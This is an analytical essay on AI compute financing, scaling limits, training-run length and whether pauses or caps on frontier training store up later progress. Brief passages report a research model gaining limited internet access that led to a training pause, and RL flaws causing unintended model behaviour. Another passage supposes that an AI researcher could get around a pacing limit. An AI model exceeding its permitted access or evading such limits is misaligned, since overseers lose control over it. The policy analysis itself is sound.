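Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a higher total than Ma because it covers nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese. The research firm TrendForce expects these nine to invest $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60 percent rather than the 50 percent it had forecast earlier. Companies now need outside money to keep their capital spending growing.

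Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of what their other businesses earned. In 2026 capital spending will take nearly all of their operating cash flow, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). The credit rating agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to invest more than their businesses bring in (negative free operating cash flow) in 2026 and 2027. S&P doesn't expect a recovery until 2029, according to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026).

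The companies are filling the gap in several ways:

| Source of money | Example from 2026 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | Nearly all of the hyperscalers' cash flow | Little is left to increase |
| Borrowing | Microsoft, $25 billion; SpaceX, $40 billion | Lenders limit their exposure to one industry |
| New shares | Meta, $95 billion planned | Existing owners hold a smaller part of the company |
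| Leases | Meta's rented data-center capacity | Rating agencies treat the commitments much like debt |
| Suppliers and partners | $26 billion of Anthropic shares | A fall in demand would hurt the supplier twice |

Some financing arrangements are hard for outsiders to evaluate. A company can set up a separate entity to own a data center, rent the building from it, and promise to make up the difference if the building is worth less than expected when the lease ends. This promise, called a residual value guarantee, makes the project safer for lenders, but the company still bears the risk. Gibson reports that S&P finds such structures complicate its credit analysis.

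Meta is the clearest case of a strong company nearing a limit. At the end of October, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, while leaving the rating itself at AA-. Estrada (2026), in *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*, gives the agency's forecasts:

| Year | Meta's capital spending | Free operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $140 billion | –$22 billion |
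| 2027 | more than $225 billion | –$71 billion |
| 2028 | $252 billion | –$39 billion |

The forecasts add up to a shortfall of $132 billion over three years. Meta's leverage, its debt relative to earnings, was about 0.1 in 2025 and could pass 1.0, S&P's threshold for the current rating, in 2027. S&P is particularly worried about Meta because its rivals can rent spare computing capacity to AI labs, while Meta has to recoup its spending through advertising and new products. Meta replies that its AI investments are already producing returns.

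S&P's negative outlook on Meta's credit rating is a fairly mild warning. It means S&P might lower the rating within two years, and one step down would still leave Meta well within investment grade, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). S&P's forecast that spending growth will drop from over 60 percent in 2027 to about 12 percent in 2028 matters more for the pace of AI progress.

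### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is having more trouble raising money. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that it has since cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, and was still struggling to complete the round in early December. It has also put off its stock-market listing until the first half of 2027. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in a recent quarter. At that rate, $20 billion would cover about four and a half months of losses. It can't easily borrow instead, because it has no official credit rating.

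OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year, enough to cover more than two years of losses at the same rate. Investors have become less willing to pay OpenAI's price, but they haven't stopped funding it.

Anthropic had no such difficulty. In November it announced that its initial public offering had raised $93.5 billion, including $1.9 billion that went to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26 billion of shares to seven companies that supply chips or cloud computing, among them Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and TSMC. The previous record for a public offering was SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic also priced its shares above the range it had offered (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), although Kitson notes that the price was below early expectations.

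Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $118 billion it received from the two share sales, before fees, is more than enough for the first year but covers only 13 percent of the total, so customers will have to pay for most of the rest.

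AI companies might be able to pay for further growth out of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier. More than half of that, $17 billion, came in the third quarter, when the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute. A company in this position can increase its compute spending as fast as its revenue grows without raising money from investors. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports signs of strain, including slower growth and a return to operating losses, but the loss was only about 3 percent of revenue.

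OpenAI also expects its revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. But it plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, $15 billion more than it expects to earn. If revenue and compute spending both triple, the gap also triples, to $45 billion, before any other costs. So even if the forecast is right, OpenAI can keep up its current growth only by raising more money each year or spending a smaller share of its revenue on compute.

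### Is capital scarce or just selective?

Ma collects several warnings about the supply of capital. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, said that competition for capital was the fiercest of his career. A large European bank told Bloomberg that it was nearing its limit on lending to technology companies. Hock Tan of Broadcom said capital could become the biggest constraint on AI, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said it was scarce for the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Tan's and Huang's warnings are more convincing because both men sell chips to companies that need this capital, which gives them reason to play down a shortage.

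Meta has acted as if it expects a shortage of capital. It explained in a filing that it wanted to raise money before other companies took what was available. This behavior could make the shortage arrive sooner, because companies that fear one will try to raise more than they currently need, just as customers who fear a chip shortage order too many chips.

Bank of America's analysts disagree that capital is generally scarce, and think it remains ample for companies with investment-grade ratings and for projects that suppliers guarantee. The events of November mostly support them. One company received almost $120 billion that month, which would have been unlikely if the market were running out of money. OpenAI's difficulties in the same month suggest that investors are choosing between AI companies more carefully.

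If that's right, a tighter capital market might not slow the largest training runs at first. Weaker companies would order fewer chips, prices would fall, and stronger companies could buy more for the same money. The number of frontier developers would shrink before growth in the largest runs slowed. Supplier guarantees are a weak point because they rely on the profits of companies like Nvidia, which would fall in the same downturn that led lenders to claim on the guarantees.

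Whether investors keep paying in the longer run depends on revenue. Ma cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data center owners need $8.5 trillion in total revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments. Gartner expects AI to bring in at most $3.6 trillion from businesses and consumers. A gap that large would normally end a boom, but forecasts of AI revenue are very uncertain when one company's sales can grow 13-fold in a year. Companies could also invest less if they saw the gap coming, which would lower the revenue they need. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, even argues that limits on capital, power and political support could make the boom last longer.

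### Bigger projects take longer

Money isn't the only thing that slows growth. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds about a year to its lead time, the time between deciding to buy computing capacity and being able to use it. Small projects can use capacity that already exists, while larger ones have to wait for somebody to build it:

| Investment in compute | Main obstacle | Estimated lead time |
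|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

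OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the value of that compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars in about 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

Epoch AI assumes that investors pay for growth in stages, so its date is later than the 2032 or 2033 you would get by adding a year for each tenfold increase. Scaling up a thousandfold at once would be ruinous if the returns were disappointing, so investors would rather scale up tenfold, see what the products earn, and then decide about the next tenfold increase. They have to wait out the lead time at every stage, and the waits add up. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers responded with disbelief.

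The expected slowdown hasn't happened so far. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, faster than the earlier 2.2-fold growth. Investors also haven't been waiting for the results of each stage. Anthropic has made $895 billion of commitments, more than 20 times its current annual rate of compute spending, years before anyone could know what the data centers would earn. But such commitments may be less firm than they look. Kitson reports that critics have questioned OpenAI's, which are non-binding.

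The physical part of the argument has held up better, because chipmakers need factories that take years to build before they can relieve the current shortage. But some lead times can be shortened with enough effort, as xAI did with the first Colossus, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be half as large as it estimated.

Long lead times also delay the effect of a fall in spending. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips is 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, after buyers added 33 million during the year. If spending on chips then stopped growing, and price-performance improved 1.35-fold a year, buyers would still add 45 million in 2027 and 60 million in 2028. The stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, as long as owners kept the old chips running. A developer with a constant share of the world's chips could therefore,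 for several years, keep increasing the size of its training runs faster than price-performance improved.

### Runs of more than nine months don't pay

Developers can't make up for a shortage of money by running the same chips for much longer. A developer that begins a long run commits itself to the chips and methods of the day it started. If it waited, it could use better ones. Suppose that it wants a finished model by a certain date, and that chips and algorithms together improve *g*-fold a year. A run of *L* years then provides effective compute in proportion to

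L × g^(–L)

because starting a year earlier means starting with chips and algorithms that are *g* times worse. This is greatest when L = 1 / ln g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That is also Epoch AI's central estimate, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The length of training runs had been growing 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expected it to reach the limit in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips more quickly, perhaps by building faster or by spreading a run over more clusters.

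The limit on run length depends strongly on how fast algorithms improve. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace, so that algorithms improved ninefold a year, the best length for a training run would fall to less than five months. If algorithms improved only 1.9-fold a year, it would rise to about a year. If progress slowed, longer runs would therefore become worthwhile and partly offset the slowdown. Outsiders usually put OpenAI's largest runs in 2026 at three or four months, about as long as GPT-4.5's and well below the trend. Developers may already have decided that longer runs aren't worth the wait, perhaps because competitors could also release something better in the meantime.

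The calculation treats a run as fixed once it has started, which is too strict. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through with enough engineering effort, and they could presumably adopt some new methods too. But a developer that keeps changing its run gets some of the benefit of starting again.

### If algorithms need compute too

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress. They tracked progress with METR's time horizon, a measure of task length that had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

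Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth in experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Together, the two parts imply that if compute for research and development grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon also grows half as fast. This effect is much larger than that of slower growth in training runs alone, because slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress.

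Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030 and assumed that growth would then stay at its 2029–2030 rate. In these forecasts, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. A model that could do one-month tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend suggests. One that could do them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed.

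The researchers checked one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. The line flattened a little at the top, partly because the largest Llama models were trained on too little text for their size. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, and a 50 percent success rate on one-week tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

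None of this tests the most important assumption, that algorithms would improve more slowly if researchers had less compute. The two model families show only what more training compute does when the methods stay the same. The historical data can't settle the question either, because compute and time horizon both grew steadily over the same years. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that researchers' labour isn't the bottleneck, which rules out AI improving algorithms faster and faster on a fixed amount of compute. If human labour mattered as well, they find that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, so including human researchers changes the result little. Including AI researchers whose abilities grow quickly could change it much more.

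Capability has not risen in strict proportion to compute since 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising more than twice as fast, while OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold a year. For compute to explain the speedup, its growth would have had to more than double on a logarithmic scale, to over 20-fold a year. Developers got the extra speed largely by scaling up RL. A model that leaves out overhangs will fail to predict this kind of speedup, but it could still be right about the long run, once developers have used up such opportunities and progress depends on new compute again.

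### A slowdown after 2028?

Vladimir Nesov made a starker forecast in 2025, based on the cost of the machines used for the largest training runs. He expected OpenAI's Abilene site to have about 160 times as much computing power in 2026 as the machine that trained GPT-4 in 2022, a 3.55-fold increase each year. A machine like the ones behind GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 cost $4–5 billion, and he estimated that Abilene would cost $22–28 billion. If costs kept rising at the same pace, the largest machine would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought $140 billion was just about plausible but $770 billion probably wasn't, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

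Between 2022 and 2028, the computing power of the largest machine would therefore grow about 2,000-fold. With flat spending and price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050:

log 2,000 / log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

In later discussion, Nesov moved this to about 2045 because the leading companies would slowly grow richer. He estimated that making chips cheaper by removing all of Nvidia's avoidable profit would save less than three years. One reader pointed out that price-performance could also improve more slowly than 1.4-fold, because chip sales pay for the research that improves chips.

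Text would run short at about the same time. Nesov calculated that a training run on the $140 billion machine might need 1,400 trillion tokens, because the most compute-efficient designs need far more text per active parameter than older ones. Developers might have only 100 trillion usable tokens, and would have to train on them 14 times. Experiments on smaller datasets suggest that repeating text up to about five times is nearly as good as using new text, but further repeats help less and less.

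His hardware forecast has been accurate so far. He expected Abilene to have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, and by November it had just over a million. His spending limit also looks plausible. If S&P is right about Meta, a $140 billion machine would take a little over half of the company's capital spending in 2028, while a $770 billion one would cost three times that year's total. S&P also expects Meta's spending to nearly level off around 2028, and OpenAI's own projections put the slowdown at about the same time. These forecasts aren't really independent, though, because they all depend on similar guesses about when AI will pay for itself.

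Nesov was describing what would happen if AI failed to cross important thresholds before the money ran out, not predicting that it would stagnate. Events in 2026 make that failure less likely. He assumed a company could earn roughly $100 billion a year from an AI product that everyone found mildly useful. OpenAI forecasts more revenue than that for 2027, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue already amounts to $68 billion a year. Nesov also worried that RL might only bring out abilities that a model already had from pretraining. Since then, reasoning models have kept improving steadily, and one of OpenAI's models has begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

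Capital could still stop growing in 2028 if revenue disappoints. The effect on progress would then depend mainly on what happened to algorithms. With price-performance improving 1.35-fold a year and budgets flat, the time needed for a 100-fold gain in effective compute ranges from less than two years to nearly eight:

| What happens to algorithms when budgets stop growing | Algorithmic progress per year | Years per 100× step |
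|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research doubles the usual pace | 9× | 1.8 |
| They keep improving at the usual pace | 3× | 3.3 |
| They slow down because some gains depend on scale | 1.9× | 4.9 |
| They slow in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume | 1.3× | 7.9 |

At recent growth rates, a step takes 1.7 years. If AI could double the pace of algorithmic progress and sustain it without more compute, capability would grow almost as fast on flat budgets as it does now on rapidly growing ones. If algorithms need more compute to improve, flat budgets would make each step take more than four times as long.

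The speed-up at Anthropic can't show that AI would keep up that pace with a fixed supply of compute, because the company's supply was growing. Companies could find out before 2028 by giving one research team a constant amount of compute for a year and comparing its progress with that of a team whose compute grew as usual.

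## Would a pause or a cap on training store up faster progress for later?

A pause on large training runs would probably store up some faster progress for later, but not enough to return developers to their old trend. How suddenly the faster progress arrived would depend mainly on how the pause ended. Chip production may continue if a law or an agreement stops the training runs, whereas investors who lose interest in AI also stop paying for chips.

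One argument against a pause is that it would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. Suppose a government forbids training runs above a certain size. Factories keep making chips, the chips become better value, and researchers find better methods in the small experiments that the law still allows. When the government lifts the limit a few years later, developers combine the new chips and methods in one enormous run, and capabilities jump to roughly where they would have been without the limit. Society then has to deal with very powerful models without any practice on the ones in between.

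OpenAI used similar reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a strategy statement that Altman published in February 2023. The company favoured a slow takeoff that starts early, partly because an early start leaves less of a compute overhang.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that Altman undercut his own case by expanding the supply of chips. Their objection applies here too, because more chips would then pile up during any future pause. It doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests limiting chip purchases along with training as a remedy. By November 2026 Altman had himself become more open to limits. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes him as saying it would be "very wise" for AI companies to agree on common limits.

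### Catching up or only resuming

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a pause leads to a burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then catch up with where they would have been. If they instead resume at the old rate, a two-year pause delays all later progress by two years. AI Impacts expects the result to fall somewhere between these two cases.

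Suppose effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year and a pause holds it constant for two years. The table shows how many years after the start of the pause a developer would reach each of the next three 100× increases in effective compute. It ignores the few months that the first large run would take.

| Case | Jump when the pause ends | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
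| No pause | – | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Full catch-up | 225-fold | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Partial catch-up | 15-fold | 2.7 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| No catch-up | None | 3.7 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

With full catch-up, the pause delays only the first step, by less than four months. With no catch-up, it delays every step by two years, and progress is never faster than before.

By a rough estimate, a two-year pause would leave a developer six to 16 months behind. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a developer with a constant share has 6.25 times as many after two years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, its effective compute can jump 56-fold when the pause ends, which equals 18 months of ordinary growth. If algorithms improve only 1.9-fold a year, because some gains depend on large runs, the jump equals about 14 months. If the pause also stops research on algorithms, the jump comes from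 chips alone and equals eight months. To catch up completely, the developer would also have to give a single run a much larger share of its chips, which it could have done before the pause too.

Even these estimates assume that developers can use the extra chips well straight away. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. If methods improved threefold a year, those of 2018 needed about 81 times as much compute as those of 2022, so the run would have been worth about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP by 2022 standards, slightly less than GPT-3's training compute. AI Impacts also expects a 10²⁸ FLOP run to go better if the developer did a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier.

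AI progress also increases the inputs to further progress. Better models speed up research, earn revenue that pays for chips, attract investors and talented staff, and generate useful data. A pause would weaken all of these effects, so AI Impacts considers full catch-up even less realistic. It mentions one opposing effect. Frightening new capabilities might make people slow AI down, and a pause would keep those capabilities from appearing.

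How much these effects matter depends on why people are buying chips. Much of the investment in 2026 is a bet on better models, and some of it would disappear if the law prevented companies from training them. But the shortage of computing that year came largely from customers using existing models, and they would still want more computing during a pause. The stock of chips would therefore probably keep growing, but more slowly than now.

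### Has anything like this happened before?

In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, published *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and concluded that there weren't any. He looked for a technology that stopped advancing while its inputs kept improving, and then advanced unusually fast until it returned to its old trend. Some technologies' histories look like this on a graph, but that is because one design reached its limits and progress stalled until a new design took over.

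Heninger's result is only moderate evidence against the argument. An outside event rarely stops a technology while leaving its inputs unaffected, and *Cruxes for overhang* expresses doubt that any great analogue exists. Few technologies depend as directly as AI does on an input that a company can buy more of.

OpenAI's pretraining is a closer precedent, if its rapid improvement in 2026 came largely from accumulated chips and methods. That would suggest that a developer can catch up quickly in one part of training. But OpenAI had been improving its models through RL in the meantime, whereas a general pause would stop that too. OpenAI was also free to do large runs, so it had GPT-4.5 to learn from.

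OpenAI also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August 2026. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses show that a leading company can stop important training and restart it within weeks while its competitors carry on.

We can't tell from these pauses whether longer ones would store up progress. Even if OpenAI had made no progress for those 25 days, it would have missed only about a 20 percent increase in effective compute. Two weeks of its usual progress is worth about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but individual scores are uncertain by two or three points, so they would not have revealed whether a burst of catch-up growth followed. The pauses were also too short for many new chips to arrive.

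### Holding back one ingredient

A pause could backfire by leaving more algorithmic progress undiscovered when AI reaches a dangerous level. Suppose AI can take over AI research once effective compute has grown by six orders of magnitude, from any combination of money, chips and algorithms. Suppose also that algorithms can contribute five more orders of magnitude in total. If they contribute two of the six, three are left when AI takes over the research. If a pause slows algorithmic research so that they contribute only one, and money and chips supply the other five, four are left. AI could make these remaining gains quickly, because better algorithms don't need new factories, so having more of them left would make the takeoff faster.

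In this simple model, extra spending on chips does the same, since developers reach the threshold while more of the algorithms are still undiscovered. A cap on training compute does the opposite, because developers need more algorithmic progress to reach the threshold and less of it remains afterward. But a cap also leaves more unused hardware available when they get there.

Davidson criticised a model of this kind for treating the room to increase spending as fixed. That room is the gap between the largest training run and all the chips in the world, and he pointed out that it was doubling every couple of years as chip production grew. The gap has less time to grow if spending rises quickly and more if there is a long pause, and the model leaves this out. His criticism seems right. The amounts of room in such a model are also guesses, so it can show how a pause might backfire but not how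 likely that is.

### How the limit ends

Accumulated chips matter only if a limit ends or somebody can evade it. AI Impacts lists several ways that a limit might end suddenly. The limit could expire on a set date or when somebody meets a condition. A court could find it illegal, or a government could repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough.

A limit set at a fixed number of FLOP gets easier to evade over time. At $2.74 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million. If price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year, the same run will cost less than $10 million after ten years, and far more organisations could afford to exceed the limit in secret. AI Impacts notes that monitoring may also improve.

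Competition with China is perhaps the most likely reason a pause would end abruptly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A government might complete a six-month pause but abandon a three-year one in a panic. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position.

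Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. On this view, a few months' lead in research matters less than the lead in chips. An overhang might then be useful, since a country with many chips in reserve could speed up again if its rival came close, although it would be giving up its caution when it was in the greatest hurry.

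Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, provides a way to calculate how much of a pause would survive. The model follows one AI lab from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab's compute doubles every six months whatever it does, and quadrupling the compute for research doubles the speed of research. If the lab does no capability research for a while at the start and then returns to its usual share of compute, Gan's equations give

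finish in months = 12 × log₂(2^(pause / 12) + 1.83)

| Length of pause | Finish | Lasting delay | Time from restart to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | – | 18.0 months |
| 6 months | 20.4 | 2.4 months | 14.4 |
| 12 months | 23.2 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| 24 months | 30.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 |

A one-year pause therefore delays the finish by only about five months, because the lab restarts with four times the compute and works twice as fast. This partial catch-up comes only from chips, since the model doesn't include a separate stock of unused ideas. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be nearly seven months. If compute didn't grow during the pause, the delay would be the full 12 months.

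The effect also depends on when the pause happens. The lab reaches the halfway point in capability after about 15 months. If it pauses there for a year, it finishes 10.6 months late, so much more of the pause becomes lasting delay. But the second half, which contains the most dangerous models, takes a month and a half instead of three months. AI Impacts thinks that time is most valuable for safety near the end, when researchers have stronger models to study. A late pause provides such time, but the faster progress afterwards takes some of it away.

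The rush is avoidable, however. Gan shows that a lab that starts a year late can follow its original path month for month by using one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and can put the rest into safety research. The same accumulated chips can make development faster or safer, depending on the rules after the pause. If a government let the permitted size of training runs grow at the old rate, progress would follow the table's no-catch-up case however many chips had piled up. AI Impacts therefore recommends a ceiling that rises gradually over one that ends abruptly.

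Slowing research without stopping it also delays progress less than one might expect. Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that halving the share of compute for research moves the finish only from 18 months to 22.1 months, because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later level.

### What the proposals of 2026 would store up

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately "pacing the frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level arrive. People then proposed different ways to do this, and what would accumulate for later use depends on the method.

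In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, but he doesn't want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models. With current models, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants legal speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

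If companies kept training while they waited for these checks, they would keep learning how to do larger runs, and the training overhang would stay small. But finished models would accumulate inside the companies. Safety researchers could study them, but the public would have less chance to get used to them. The companies could also use the models to speed up their own research, unless the speed limits prevented that.

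Pachocki wants companies to agree on common limits for pretraining loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. While it lasted, a loss limit would slow pretraining more than a limit on training compute would, but it would also store up more progress for later. Under a compute limit, developers could still use better algorithms to improve their models, so only chips would pile up, growing about 2.5-fold a year. Under a loss limit, they couldn't use either more chips or better algorithms to lower their loss any further, and the two together grow about 7.5-fold a year.

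Larsen and colleagues consider this overhang one of the proposal's main weaknesses. Somebody could leak or steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly. They would therefore also limit progress on pretraining algorithms. That seems hard to enforce, since an idea is much easier to hide than a data center.

According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measurements but sees problems with using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what RL adds, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

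The third problem Kaplan raises is that companies would put more effort into RL, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

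AI Impacts doubted that developers would switch like this. It questioned whether people who work on scaling up training can easily move to algorithms, and asked why a company that could make faster algorithmic progress wasn't already doing so. For RL, the evidence favours Kaplan. When OpenAI went back to smaller pretraining runs after GPT-4.5, its models still improved quickly.

Progress that moves into RL isn't stored up, because it reaches the models immediately. So Kaplan's fear that a loss limit would let too much progress continue is the opposite of the worry about overhang. Larsen and colleagues agree that continued RL would make the overhang somewhat smaller, but they think RL on existing pretrained models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around the limit. And if the limit ended suddenly, developers could apply RL methods developed over several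 more years to a much better pretrained model, which OpenAI couldn't do with GPT-4.5.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research directly. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and research that improves capabilities would get at most 15 percent. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company spends 64 percent of its compute on such research before the cap. By returning to that share on the day the cap ended, it could raise its research compute about fourfold, or nearly 11-fold if its chips had grown 2.5-fold in the meantime. It might move more slowly, because it would have promised much of that compute to customers.

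The table compares these proposals with some other options that the AI Futures Project has suggested.

| Limit | What accumulates | If the limit ends suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| All compute serves customers | Chips | Research restarts with more compute than before |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Chips and pretraining methods | Much larger pretraining runs, followed by improved RL |
| At most 15 percent of compute for capabilities research | Chips in other uses | Companies move the chips back |
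| AI research uses only models at least nine months old | Better AI researchers | Research speeds up at once |
| Outside checks before release | Finished models | Companies release several models close together |
| Ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe | Chips, though safety research can use some of them | As with a pause, if companies drop the ceiling altogether |

The ceiling on monthly risk has the advantage of limiting how quickly a lab can catch up. In Gan's model, the danger each month depends partly on how fast capabilities are rising, so a lab could speed up and stay under the ceiling only as its safety research made each gain less dangerous. But somebody has to measure the risk, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

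Any of these limits would work better if it applied to every company. Gan finds that with three labs racing, a common rule could stretch the 18-month takeoff to 69 months, but one lab's slowdown would lengthen it much less because its rivals would slow down only partly. A lab that slows down alone also may not store up many unused chips, because it can rent them to a competitor, as xAI did with Colossus 1.

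### When would an overhang make a pause harmful?

Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, but argue that this makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. A one-year pause would then do more harm than good only if faster progress afterwards made each later gain more than about 2.8 times as dangerous, leaving aside the danger from models already in use during the pause.

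That makes pausing look fairly attractive, but an important assumption in the model favours it. Gan assumes that the danger of training a stronger AI system depends on how far capabilities rise, not on how quickly, so a jump is no worse in total than the same gain spread over a year. People who worry about overhang think a jump is worse, because governments and safety researchers need time to react to each new level. The 36 percent figure is also based on judgement rather than measurement, since Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's estimate that a year's delay under strict safety rules would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent.

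If safety research were half as productive, a year of it would cut the danger only to about 60 percent of its original level, and a rush that made each gain 1.7 times as dangerous would cancel the benefit. During a pause, a lab could get some evidence on how much its safety research reduces the danger by checking whether its new methods still work on the next, stronger model before it trains the one after that.

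## How many copies of a new model could existing hardware run?

The cluster that trains a large model can run tens of thousands of copies of it as soon as training ends, and the largest clusters of 2026 could run millions. We can estimate the number because running a model uses part of the same arithmetic as training it. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP per parameter. Training also does this, then uses about four more FLOP per parameter to calculate how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

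At equal utilisation, a cluster can therefore generate three times as many tokens as it trained on in the time that training took:

copies = 3 × training tokens / (seconds of training × tokens per second per copy)

The model's size cancels out of the calculation. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same cluster could generate 45 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that is about 104,000 copies. People speak at roughly three tokens a second, so each copy would produce text more than ten times as fast.

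A larger training budget increases the number of copies if it is spent on more chips. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a developer with ten times the chips for the same 100 days should train a model 2.8 times as large on about 3.5 times as much text. The new cluster could run 370,000 copies of the larger model, or about a million of the old one. If the developer instead doubles its compute by training for 200 days on the same chips, the model is larger, so the cluster can run about a quarter fewer copies.

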